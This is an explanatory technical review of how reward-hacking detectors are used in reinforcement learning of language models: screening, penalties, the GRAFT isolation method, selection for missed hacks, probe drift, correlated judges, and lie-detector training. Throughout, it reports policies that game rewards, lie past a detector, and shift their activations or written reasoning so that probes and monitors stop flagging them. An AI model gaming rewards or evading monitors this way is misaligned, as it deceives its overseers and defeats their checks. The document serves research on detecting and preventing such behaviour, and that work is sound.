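A developer who runs a detector during reinforcement learning can drop a flagged answer from the policy update (screening), subtract from its reward (a penalty), or let it change only a set of extra parameters that the developer later removes (isolation). All three methods need a fast detector, because it has to label every answer the policy writes. Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps in their coding environment with 256 answers per step, or 102,400 answers in one run. GRIFT takes 2.8 minutes per answer, so it would need about 200 days to label them all on a single machine.

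### Screening inside GRPO

When the detector flags an answer, Wong and colleagues leave its reward out of the group's mean and standard deviation and set its policy-gradient term to zero. The KL term still applies to the answer's tokens, which keeps the total KL loss comparable to that in runs without screening.

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a hard problem in the coding environment: one honest solution, four hacks and 11 failures that compile. The detector flags three of the hacks. Each answer's advantage is then:

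| | No detector | Screening | Penalty of 3.0 | Penalty of 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +1.48 | +2.35 | +2.65 | +1.91 |
| Missed hack | +1.48 | +2.35 | +2.65 | +1.91 |
| Flagged hack | +1.48 | 0 | −0.38 | −1.69 |
| Failed attempt | −0.67 | −0.43 | −0.38 | +0.11 |

Screening removes the push towards the three flagged hacks but raises the advantage of the one the detector missed, because fewer high rewards remain in the group. The total push towards hacking falls by only 60%, although the detector caught 75% of the hacks.

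If the detector flags every answer that passed, the remaining answers all have the same reward and an advantage of zero, so the prompt adds nothing to the policy gradient. Heavy screening shrinks the effective batch, so any hack the detector misses has more influence on the update.

As in rejection fine-tuning, the policy doesn't learn to imitate flagged hacks, but it is hardly trained directly against hacking either. The KL term pulls the policy slightly back towards the reference model, but Wong and colleagues give that term a weight of only 0.001. Unlike rejection fine-tuning, GRPO also makes failed answers less likely. The larger practical difference is that screening repeats the selection at every step. A kind of hack that the detector misses can spread over hundreds of steps, and developers have no finished dataset to inspect before training.

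Some developers treat confirmed and suspected hacks differently. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on training command-line agents, describes excluding confirmed hacks from training and flagging suspicious attempts for further review.

### How large a penalty has to be

The default penalty in Wong and colleagues' coding environment equals the reward for passing the tests, 3.0 points. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both hacks and honest attempts, and the policy solves 35% of problems honestly. The expected rewards are:

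- hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8
- honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

On average, then, an honest attempt earns more than a hack. But GRPO compares answers to the same problem, and the solve rate varies between problems. On a problem with a 20% solve rate, honest attempts and hacks both earn 0.8 on average. On a problem the policy never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.2 and a hack earns 0.8, so the update favours the hack.

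For a penalty *P*, recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and honest solve rate *s*, a hack earns less than an honest attempt only if

*P*(*r* − *f*) > 3(1 − *s*).

The table applies this to three of the detectors that Wong and colleagues measured on coding answers:

| Detector | Penalty needed at a 35% solve rate | Penalty needed on problems the policy never solves |
|---|---|---|
| Deception probe, middle threshold | 4.7 | 7.2 |
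| Judge: Qwen3 235B | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Judge: Kimi K2.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

By this estimate, a penalty of 3.0 was much too small for the probe and slightly too small for Qwen3 235B, even before the policy learned to evade either detector. Most of Wong and colleagues' runs with these two detectors did end in hacking.

A developer can make up for low recall with a larger penalty, which is impossible with screening, but a large penalty can also reinforce failed attempts. In the 16-answer example, a penalty of 6.0 pulls the group's mean below 0.5, so even a failed attempt gets a positive advantage if the detector doesn't flag it. This can lead the policy to stop solving problems. When Wong and colleagues doubled the weight and made the penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated, with the policy writing short programs that had low probe scores, such as one that simply returned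 its input. Such collapses were rare across the whole study, occurring in 12 of 670 runs.

Penalties work better when the detector is exact. Khalifa and colleagues used them in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment where a program can identify every hack, and the true reward recovered and kept improving. Raising the penalty also reduced hacking on tasks outside the training environment, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. Khalifa and colleagues still recommend filtering the data before reinforcement learning when a one-time check is feasible, and using a penalty otherwise.

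### A stronger signal suppresses more hacking but can distort the probe

Wong and colleagues tested how strongly a detector should influence the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with ten random seeds per setup. In the coding environment, they varied the size of the penalty, the detector's threshold, and whether they used a proportional penalty, a fixed penalty or screening.

They summarised the strength of the signal as *monitor reward dominance*, which is the average penalty per answer divided by the average size of the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. If a tenth of answers receive a penalty of 3.0 and the average answer otherwise earns 1.1 points, the dominance is about 0.27.

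Higher dominance correlated with less hacking (r = −0.65). Low-weight and low-recall penalties did not reduce hacking. In those runs, the hack still produced a net gain in reward despite the occasional penalty, so the policy could keep hacking without evading the detector.

Higher dominance also went with more *representation drift*. Wong and colleagues measured drift by running the probe on the same answers with the trained policy's activations and with the original model's, then subtracting the original model's score from the policy's. A negative difference means the policy's internal representations have changed so that the probe gives the same text a lower suspicion score. The correlation between dominance and this difference was −0.24, which is fairly weak, since dominance accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift. The judges' dominance stayed between 0 and 0.15, too narrow a range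 for a useful analysis.

Screening with a probe eliminated the drift, plausibly because it puts less pressure on the policy to lower its probe scores. A penalty makes a flagged answer worse than an otherwise identical unflagged one, so the update directly rewards lower probe scores, even among failed answers. Screening neither favours nor penalises flagged answers, which weakens that pressure. Some screened runs still ended in hacking, because the probe already missed certain hacks and those continued to receive full reward. Screening brought no benefit with judges, which score only the text and so are unaffected by changes in the policy's activations.

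A probe can also work as a penalty if its training data closely matches the hacks. Wong and colleagues repeated the three runs that had supplied the training data for their coding probe, with the probe as a penalty. Hacking did not break out, and there was no drift. The probe also suppressed hacking in runs with seven new seeds, but the average drift there was −0.32. Its readings were therefore becoming less reliable even though the policy looked well behaved. These runs used a medium-difficulty problem set, which may have made hacking easier to suppress.

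Jiang and colleagues also penalised the policy using a probe trained on hacks from the same kind of coding task. This produced the lowest share of cheating without calibration or an extra model pass, and the probe kept detecting shortcuts in the policy's own answers as training went on. When they instead used a detector based on the wording of the code, the policy learned to evade it.

### Easier problems reduce hacking

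Wong and colleagues also tested an easier set of training problems. Without any detector, all ten runs on their standard set of 992 problems, which had a starting solve rate of 20%, ended in hacking. On an easier set of the same size, with a starting solve rate of 49%, 60% of runs ended in hacking, and it began about 70 steps later on average. The models trained on the easier set also scored about 4 percentage points higher on the same test problems.

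This fits how GRPO works, since a hack gets a smaller advantage when more of the other answers to the same problem earn the reward without hacking.

Wong and colleagues extended the runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether easier problems had only delayed the hacking. The hacking rates hardly changed. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first can make hacking start earlier, but this doesn't contradict Wong and colleagues' result, because reordering keeps the hard problems in the training data.

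Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests had less effect. Ordinary attempts earned more, so the first hacks had a smaller advantage. Hacking still broke out, and the delay was not statistically significant.

### Redesigned monitors in medical chat and biography writing

Wong and colleagues then applied these findings to two other environments. They lowered the detectors' thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some hard prompts with easier ones. They also used probes for screening instead of penalties, and used a more capable model for judges.

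In the medical chat environment, the policy answers a patient who suggests a diagnosis, and the suggestion is wrong half the time. The policy receives a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. The original probe did not reduce hacking. Compared with no detector, the redesigned probe lowered the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, but it also lowered performance by 1.2 points. The redesigned judge lowered the hacking rate by 23.2 points without affecting performance.

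The probe achieved this despite being a poor classifier, with an AUC of 0.65. At the lower threshold it flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of honest answers, leaving 25% of hacks and 52% of honest answers in the update. At the original threshold it would have left 82% of hacks and 90% of honest answers, hardly changing the ratio of hacks to honest answers.

The biography environment rewards one-paragraph biographies for detail, factual accuracy and quality, with double weight on detail. Without a detector, the policy learned to pack its answers with invented facts. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 and its accuracy score fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

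The redesigned judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, and accuracy rose to 0.32. The lower threshold and the stronger judge both mattered. The original judge, Qwen3 235B, had not helped, and its static test suggests a reason. On 93 labeled biographies, it flagged 29% of hacks and 25% of honest answers, and penalising both at such similar rates does little to discourage hacking.

The redesigned probe mostly failed here, reducing hacking by only 9 points while accuracy stayed at 0.11. Its recall was 68% on labeled examples but only about 30% on the hacks that appeared as hacking rose rapidly during training. Screening and the easier prompts slightly increased hacking with this probe, so neither change is a safe default. Lowering the threshold also can't help much if the probe scores the policy's new hacks like ordinary samples.

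### Why the first benchmark favoured penalties

In a first benchmark of the coding environment, which Wong and colleagues published in December 2025, penalties looked better than screening. Each setup had three runs of 200 steps. With a probe as the detector, one screening run ended in hacking and no penalty runs did. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, two screening runs ended in hacking. Across all detectors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

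Screening had one advantage, which was that at the same detector accuracy, the models trained with it solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). Under screening, a false positive only removes an honest answer from training, whereas a penalty pushes the policy away from that answer.

The probe also over-screened in one run of the benchmark, flagging more than half of all answers. The few hacks it missed came to dominate the updates.

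The 2026 results on probes probably differ from the 2025 results because the probes were trained on different data. The 2025 probe was trained on hacks from the same coding environment, while the main 2026 probe was trained on general examples of deception. When Wong and colleagues used a closely matched probe in 2026, penalties again suppressed hacking. Longer training also gave the policy more time to change its representations.

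The 2025 benchmark used three seeds, which were too few to reveal some failures. Screening with perfect labels left a hacking rate of 0.9% in that benchmark, but hacking emerged in four of ten runs with the same kind of screening in the later experiments. A workshop paper from the same project, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added the medical environment. Its best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

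### Isolating detected hacks with GRAFT

Screening and penalties both favour hacks that the detector misses over hacks it catches. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, propose a method that avoids this by leaving the reward alone. The method, GRAFT, lets the policy learn the detected hacks in a part of the network that the developer can delete:

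1. Freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons to every layer, the *retain adapter* and the *forget adapter*. In Qwen3-8B, they add about 0.7% to the number of parameters.
2. Sample answers with both adapters switched on and run the detector.
3. Compute the advantages from the unchanged rewards, but use only the unflagged answers for the group's mean.
4. Let unflagged answers update both adapters. Let flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
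5. Alongside this, train the retain adapter by itself in an "anchor" environment where hacking is impossible.
6. After training, delete the forget adapter.

The doubling in step 4 compensates for blocking one of two equally large adapters. Without it, the policy would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, so the detector would in effect act as a penalty. Adam, the standard optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This would cancel out the doubling, so GRAFT estimates that size from the gradients before blocking.

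#### Results against penalties and screening

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code with a detector that caught every trivially passing test and no other hack. The model hacked 4.7% of the time at the start. With a penalty on flagged answers, it stopped replacing the test with a trivial one but learned to delete the rule that each number may appear only once. It did so in about 26% of answers, while a developer relying on the detector would have seen no hacking.

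With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, total hacking fell to 1.6%, and the model solved 79.2% of puzzles in a version without the loophole, up from 60.2% before training. When they let flagged answers update both adapters and still deleted one at the end, the model hacked about 22% of the time, so deleting an adapter was not enough without isolating the flagged answers.

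The comparison with screening comes from six toy environments and a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M. In one environment, the model answers simple questions about objects and gets a small bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The detector misses "indeed", and the model trained with a penalty learned to use it constantly. Across the six environments, penalties and screening nearly eliminated the detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. GRAFT reduced both kinds, and its hacking rate stayed below that of penalties even when the detector caught only 10% of the detectable hacks. However, its task performance was often worse. The toy runs had no separate anchor environment. The retain adapter instead trained on a small share of answers with an ordinary penalty, so these runs combine isolation with some penalising.

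Ward and colleagues also compared GRAFT with filtering in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding attempts, half of them hacks, with labels for only 20% of the hacks. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks, roughly the same as the original model. However, ignoring an explicit instruction isn't necessarily desirable. Without the prompt, the differences between the models were unclear. Each method had only one training run and 99 test tasks.

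#### Why undetected hacks may disappear too

Undetected hacks still earn full reward under GRAFT and update the retain adapter, yet they stay rare. Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for this. The first is that a policy already earning the reward with a detected hack gains nothing by switching to an undetected one. This fits the Countdown-Code results, where undetected hacks never became more common than they were at the start.

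The other two concern the forget adapter. If it has already made undetected hacks likely, the update to the retain adapter will be smaller. The forget adapter may also absorb more of that update because it already contains features related to hacking. The evidence for both is limited.

All three explanations require either that detected and undetected hacks share something or that detected hacks are frequent enough to crowd out the rest. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in a toy addition task, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time.

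#### When isolation fails

GRAFT allows the policy to hack during training, which can leave too few honest answers to learn from. In one version of a sorting task, the policy tried to hack on every prompt and did not learn to sort under GRAFT. Penalties did slightly better because they made honest attempts worthwhile on more prompts. Some useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed.

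The anchor environment can also be hard to supply. Ward and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but in the toy tasks performance fell to nearly zero in two environments and below the original model's in a third.

GRAFT's researchers chose environments where penalties were known to fail, and their detectors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules. None of those experiments used a judge model as the detector, or agents that act over many turns. The only multi-turn test used supervised fine-tuning. When only half the Countdown-Code prompts allowed hacking, *inoculation prompting* did as well as GRAFT. This method adds an instruction to hack during training and removes it afterwards, and it needs no detector while training runs.

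### Matching the use to the detector

A developer with several detectors can combine these methods, for example by penalising what an exact check finds and isolating what a narrower rule finds. The pairings below rest mostly on experiments with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer:

| Detector | Most suitable use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check of every answer | Penalty, or a one-time filter before reinforcement learning | Both suppressed hacking and preserved performance in Countdown-Code |
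| Probe trained on hacks from the same environment | Penalty, with regular checks for drift | It suppressed hacking, but drift appeared in new runs |
| Probe trained on other data | Screening at a low threshold | Screening prevented drift and worked in medical chat, but not for biographies |
| Capable judge | Penalty at a low threshold | Screening brought no benefit with judges |
| Judge that flags hacks and honest answers at similar rates | None until the judge improves | A penalty can't separate the two kinds of answer |
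| Reliable rule for one kind of hack | GRAFT, if the policy still writes enough honest answers | Penalties and screening shifted hacking to the kinds the rule missed |

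## How the detector's errors shape the policy

Filtering, screening and penalties all use the detector's labels to decide which answers the policy learns from. Some of those labels are wrong, and training tends to make the hacks the detector misses more common.

### Why training favours the hacks a detector misses

Suppose a policy writes two hacks for the same problem. Both pass the tests, but the detector flags only one. The filter drops that one and keeps the other, so fine-tuning makes the policy more likely to write the kind of hack the detector misses. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the detector and no goal of deceiving it. Insects become resistant to a pesticide in the same way, because the spray kills the susceptible ones and the rest breed.

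*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this selection for reinforcement learning with a fixed check that accepts every correct answer and some hacks. A reward check followed by a detector fits this description if neither rejects correct work. Training maximises *p*, the share of answers that the check accepts, whether they are correct or hacks.

Let *q* be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the policy's weights would have to move to make correct answers, accepted hacks and rejected answers more likely. The log odds *z* of accepted hacks against correct answers then change at the rate

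d*z*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + *q*‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The second term in the brackets is never negative and grows with *q*, so accepted hacks help reinforce themselves. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers, and negative if those changes favour correct answers over hacks. If the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second, learning the task reduces the hack's share even though the detector missed it.

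Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can identify the missed hacks from the training record. The prompts, answers, labels and gradients would be the same whichever accepted answers were wrong, because the update doesn't depend on whether an accepted answer is correct. The proof assumes no outside knowledge of correctness, which an audit provides by determining whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In an experiment with a language model, Moya and colleagues used such audits to correct the updates, which reversed a decline in correctness.

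### Random errors and systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is truly right or wrong, and systematic if it also depends on the problem or on other properties of the answer. If a detector misses every hack of a certain kind, its errors are systematic, and the policy can learn to write that kind. Random errors, such as missing each hack with a 10% probability, give the policy no pattern to learn.

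Two detectors with the same recall can therefore have opposite effects. Suppose that a fifth of attempts are hacks, honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, and both detectors have 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The first detector misses a random tenth of the hacks, and the second always misses the same tenth. Under the assumptions of the earlier three-round calculation, hacks make up 7% of attempts after one round with either detector. After three rounds, hacks make up 0.7% of attempts with the first detector and 40% with the second.

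Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic checking errors on sums of long decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B by reinforcement learning with errors added to the checker. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly just slowed learning. Systematically accepting wrong answers, which corresponds to a detector missing hacks, did lasting damage.

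In one version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular trigger word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports that the model reached 85.6% accuracy with an exact checker, 64.3% with one trigger word and 0.6% with another. The first word fitted easily into a correct solution, while the second went with a style of answer in which the model made up its result.

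To explain such differences, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average true advantage of the answers that contained a given phrase:

C(*t*) = (1 / |S_t|) · Σ A\*(*y*), summed over the answers *y* in S_t,

where S_t is the set of answers containing phrase *t*, and A\* is the advantage that an exact checker would have given. Accuracy collapsed when the phrase was common at the start and C was negative. It levelled off too low when the phrase was common and C was positive, because nearly every answer soon earned the reward and there was little left to learn from. Rare phrases with a negative C usually died out.

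A hack that leaves the task undone is a wrong answer, so its true advantage is never above average. By this account, the most dangerous missed hacks are kinds already common when training starts. A rare kind may die out, but hacks that always work and phrases in arithmetic answers may well behave differently.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict the policy's final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the policy's accuracy levelled off too low. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the policy's accuracy ended up even lower.

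Policies also vary in how much random error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark after the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the survey's 46 policy-training studies use a Qwen model.

### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

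Wong and colleagues compared random and systematic errors in their coding environment. They flipped a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels to simulate detectors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy, then used these as penalties, as they had with real detectors. The 70% and 90% simulated detectors matched or beat real probes and judges of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving performance. The deception probe and the Qwen3 235B judge started with accuracies of 76% and 86%, both higher than the 70% simulation's.

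An accuracy of 70% is still too low. With a penalty of 3.0 and a 35% solve rate, a hack would earn 1.4 points on average under the 70% detector and an honest attempt 0.65, so training would still favor hacking. Matching the real detectors also shows little, since most runs with them ended in hacking. Nobody could use a simulated detector in practice, because it needs the true labels. But the comparison suggests that a pattern in the errors can do more harm than a small drop in accuracy.

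Two of the judges, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B, were almost indistinguishable before training. Yet the policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. The more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, although four judges are too few to establish a rule. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

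Another example is the biography probe, whose recall fell from 68% on labeled examples to about 30% on the hacks that emerged in training. The new hacks may have differed from the labeled ones. Selection could also have contributed, because the only hacks the policy trained on were ones the probe had missed.

When Wong and colleagues used a probe as a penalty, hacking first spread through answers that the probe already misjudged. The policy's activations shifted only after hacking had become common. This order fits the selection account, in which training first exploits the detector's existing errors.

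Gupta and Joshi report that one answer checker was far more accurate than its rival on a fixed set of answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Very large differences in accuracy do seem to matter, however. In another study, judges with accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

### Why a spare detector may fail too

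An obvious precaution is to keep one detector out of training and use it to check the result. Wong and colleagues tested how well this works with judges. In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B as the penalty, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. They then scored the same runs with three judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Used in training? | Drop in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
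|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | 43% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 34% | 19% to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | No | 30% | 12% to 48% |

The spare judges lost 70% to 80% as much accuracy as the judge used in training. The intervals are wide and cover only three runs, and Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have lost less. Still, a developer relying on one of these spare judges would have had much less protection than its accuracy before training suggested.

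The likely reason is that language models make similar mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on 1,000 items that had nothing to do with reward hacking. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was φ = 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

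*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

If further judges were equally correlated, even a very large panel would be worth only about 1/φ, or 2.6, independent ones.

A held-out detector should therefore rely on different evidence from the detector that filters the training data. If a judge does the filtering, the held-out detector could be a set of hidden tests, a comparison of the test files, a counterfactual test or a person reading a random sample of unflagged answers. Developers should avoid using it to choose between checkpoints or thresholds, because every such choice favours policies whose hacks it misses. This advice follows from how selection works and from the correlations between judges, but nobody has tested it directly.

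### Honesty and evasion in training with a lie detector

The best-known early warning about training on a detector's labels came from Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and penalised the model when the monitor found plans to hack. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, but the penalty did not always stop the hacking.

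Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, then investigated when this happens. Their subject was lying, but the incentive is the same as in reward hacking, since a lie that gets past the detector earns more than the truth. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. The experiment had four steps:

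1. Train a lie detector on 5% of the data. It is a linear classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
2. Run the detector on the remaining answers. Give a truthful answer a value of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.
3. Use these values to simulate a person choosing between the two answers to each question. The simulated person prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.
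4. Train the model on the choices, using either GRPO or DPO (direct preference optimisation).

GRPO is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers the policy writes itself. A reward model trained on the choices scores them. DPO is off-policy and learns directly from the fixed pairs of answers, which other models wrote. In both cases, Cundy and Gleave used the detector only to label the data. It read the original model's activations rather than the policy's, so the policy could not affect it by changing its own activations.

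GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers were lies. Three of the policies illustrate the range of results:

| Training method | Detector's recall | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The share of lies under GRPO jumped to more than 85% when the detector's recall fell below roughly 70% to 75%. Under DPO, the share rose gradually as recall fell and stayed below 25% at realistic recall levels.

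The policy evidently learned a pattern in the detector's errors, since average rewards alone don't explain the jump. If recall is *r*, a lie gets an average reward of 2 − 3*r* and the truth gets 1, so lying gets more reward only when recall is below one third. At 57% recall, a policy that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should have become honest. The trained policy instead lied in 93% of its answers, and the detector missed almost all of those lies. A reward model that was better at learning from the labels led to more lying at the same recall.

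When the detector's recall was about 68%, the strength of the KL term made a large difference. A coefficient below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while increasing it moved the share of lies towards zero. At about 91% recall the KL term mattered much less, and under DPO it made no significant difference. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers now train reasoning models with ever weaker KL terms, so large training runs may not get this protection.

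In the policy that lied most, many of the lies scored just below the detector's threshold, well above typical honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. Checking the distribution of scores can therefore reveal a problem that counting flags would miss.

These results come from one dataset and mostly from one 8-billion-parameter model. The reference model was honest, but a policy whose hacks have to be filtered out has already begun to hack, so keeping it close to its starting point would preserve some of the hacking.

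### Does a single round of filtering avoid the problem?

In a single round of rejection fine-tuning, the policy generates all its answers before training starts, so it gets no feedback from the detector on new behavior it might try during training. Cundy and Gleave consider such feedback the main reason GRPO led to more lying than DPO.

Their experiment also included a step much like rejection fine-tuning. Before GRPO or DPO, they fine-tuned the model for one epoch on the answers the simulated person had chosen, including undetected lies. The resulting model did not lie at a substantial rate, and lowering the detector's recall had little or no effect. They suggest that one epoch on such noisy data may be too little to learn the pattern. Missed hacks could have more influence in Wang and colleagues' repair, which used five epochs and hacks that the policy had written itself.

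Theory also suggests that a single round of fine-tuning on filtered samples puts less pressure on the policy to produce missed hacks than reinforcement learning does. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that this kind of fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. If *u* is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, an accepted answer adds *u* to the reinforcement learning objective but 1 + log *u* to the lower bound. A missed hack whose probability triples therefore adds 3 to the objective but only about 2.1 to the bound, and the gap widens as the policy moves further from the old one.

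*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) states that dropping the negative examples keeps the objective bounded and the training stable. But it also notes that a model trained this way can quickly learn to imitate the filtered data, which here includes any reward hacks the detector missed.

Repeated rounds weaken these protections. Each new round samples from a policy that has already moved towards the missed hacks. It also resets the old probability in *u* to the new, higher value, so the discount on further increases starts again from zero. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that when rewards are binary and every token in an answer gets an equal share of the credit, GRPO amounts to repeated supervised fine-tuning on filtered answers. The main difference is that GRPO also trains on rejected answers.

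*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on verified samples and found that refreshing the samples three times closed part of the gap between them. This suggests that a model learns more from repeated filtering than from one round, but less than from reinforcement learning. If it learns more about the task, it probably also learns more about the detector's errors, but the comparison did not measure that.

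More rounds of training don't necessarily make the problem worse if the detector improves between them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated training on human preferences, using a second model as the true reward. The policy exploited the reward model less in later rounds, as the reward models came closer to the true reward, but the gains levelled off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, but it limited how much the policy could improve.

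Researchers have measured the advantage of off-policy training for lies and DPO, and the loss of detector accuracy in reinforcement learning. Repeated rejection fine-tuning may erode a detector in the same way, but this is an inference, since none of these studies tracked a detector's recall over several rounds of filtering. A single round looks clearly safer than reinforcement learning with the same detector. A developer who plans several rounds should label a fresh sample of unflagged answers after each one, refit the detector on that sample, and consider going back to the original checkpoint.

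### What false positives teach the policy

False positives also shape the policy by making some honest behaviour less rewarding. Egashira and colleagues showed this with a checker that rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. The models first dropped the format and then learned the task, reaching about the same accuracy as models trained with an exact checker.

In a more extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected almost everything, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy recovered. A developer tracking only accuracy would have seen slow progress followed by success, but missed the switch to Chinese. A hacking detector could also remove honest habits without the developer noticing, as in the earlier example of programs that print test cases.

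A policy can adapt like this only if some honest answers pass the filter. If a detector flags every honest solution to a certain type of problem, the filtered set contains no honest examples of that type. False alarms may also be more common on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. That checker tested for correctness, not hacks, but a hack detector with the same tendency would mostly remove honest answers to hard problems, where they are scarcest.

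False positives can also increase dishonesty. In the main experiment by Cundy and Gleave, a reliable labeler reviewed every flagged answer, so a false positive added labeling costs but did not penalize a truthful answer. In a cheaper version without this review, every flagged answer got −1, whether it was truthful or a lie. Most policies were honest when recall was between 80% and 90%, but lying increased again between 90% and 100%, where false positives became frequent.

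The paper's explanation is that false alarms provide extra information about the detector. If it flags only lies, avoiding flags and telling the truth are nearly the same thing. Once it also flags some truthful answers, the training data shows the difference between the two. The result is preliminary, and the increase at 95% recall came largely from a single policy.

Wong and colleagues found that false alarms can damage the detector even when the policy never hacks. In one run with a probe penalty at a low threshold, the probe initially flagged about 60% of answers, all wrongly. By step 400 it flagged almost none, and hacking had not appeared. But the policy's activations had shifted, and the probe's recall on a separate set of known hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%. Although the run looked like a success, the probe would probably have missed many hacks if the policy had started hacking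 later.

Filtering is less likely to cause such a shift because it doesn't directly reward lower detector scores. With filtering, false alarms usually do less harm than missed hacks, as the earlier calculations showed. Gupta and Joshi cite code-generation experiments in which two checkers had the same TPR − FPR. The policy scored 16.0 when the checker's errors were mostly rejecting good answers and 14.6 when they were mostly accepting bad ones, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

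Accepting some false alarms in exchange for higher recall therefore makes sense, as long as someone reviews a sample of the flagged answers. The reviewer can return the honest ones to the training set and note what they have in common. If the detector keeps flagging one kind of honest answer, the developer can correct the detector before the policy learns to avoid such answers.

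## What a perfectly accurate filter can leave behind

A perfect detector would avoid most of the problems described so far, which come from a detector's mistakes. It would still leave fewer hard prompts in the training set, and the model could still hack more after fine-tuning even though every label is correct. The label records only whether the answer is a hack, but fine-tuning makes every token of the response more likely, including the reasoning.

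### Training on honest answers can increase hacking

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on coding problems. Each prompt included test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three integers, and the wrong test gave 20 as the answer for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by special-casing it, which means hardcoding the expected output. Azarbal and colleagues counted any special-casing as a hack.

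The experiment went as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to each problem, with a system prompt telling the model to pass the tests even if it has to special-case them. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini hacked 28% of the time.
2. Label the answers with a judge model, and pick one random non-hack for each problem that has any.
3. Check the selected answers by hand. The final set had 146 answers and no known hacks.
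4. Fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on this set without the system prompt.
5. Measure hacking on new problems of the same kind, with and without the system prompt.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more than the original GPT-4o-mini. In a control run, Azarbal and colleagues kept the system prompt during fine-tuning, and hacking fell. The increase therefore came from removing the prompt between sampling and training.

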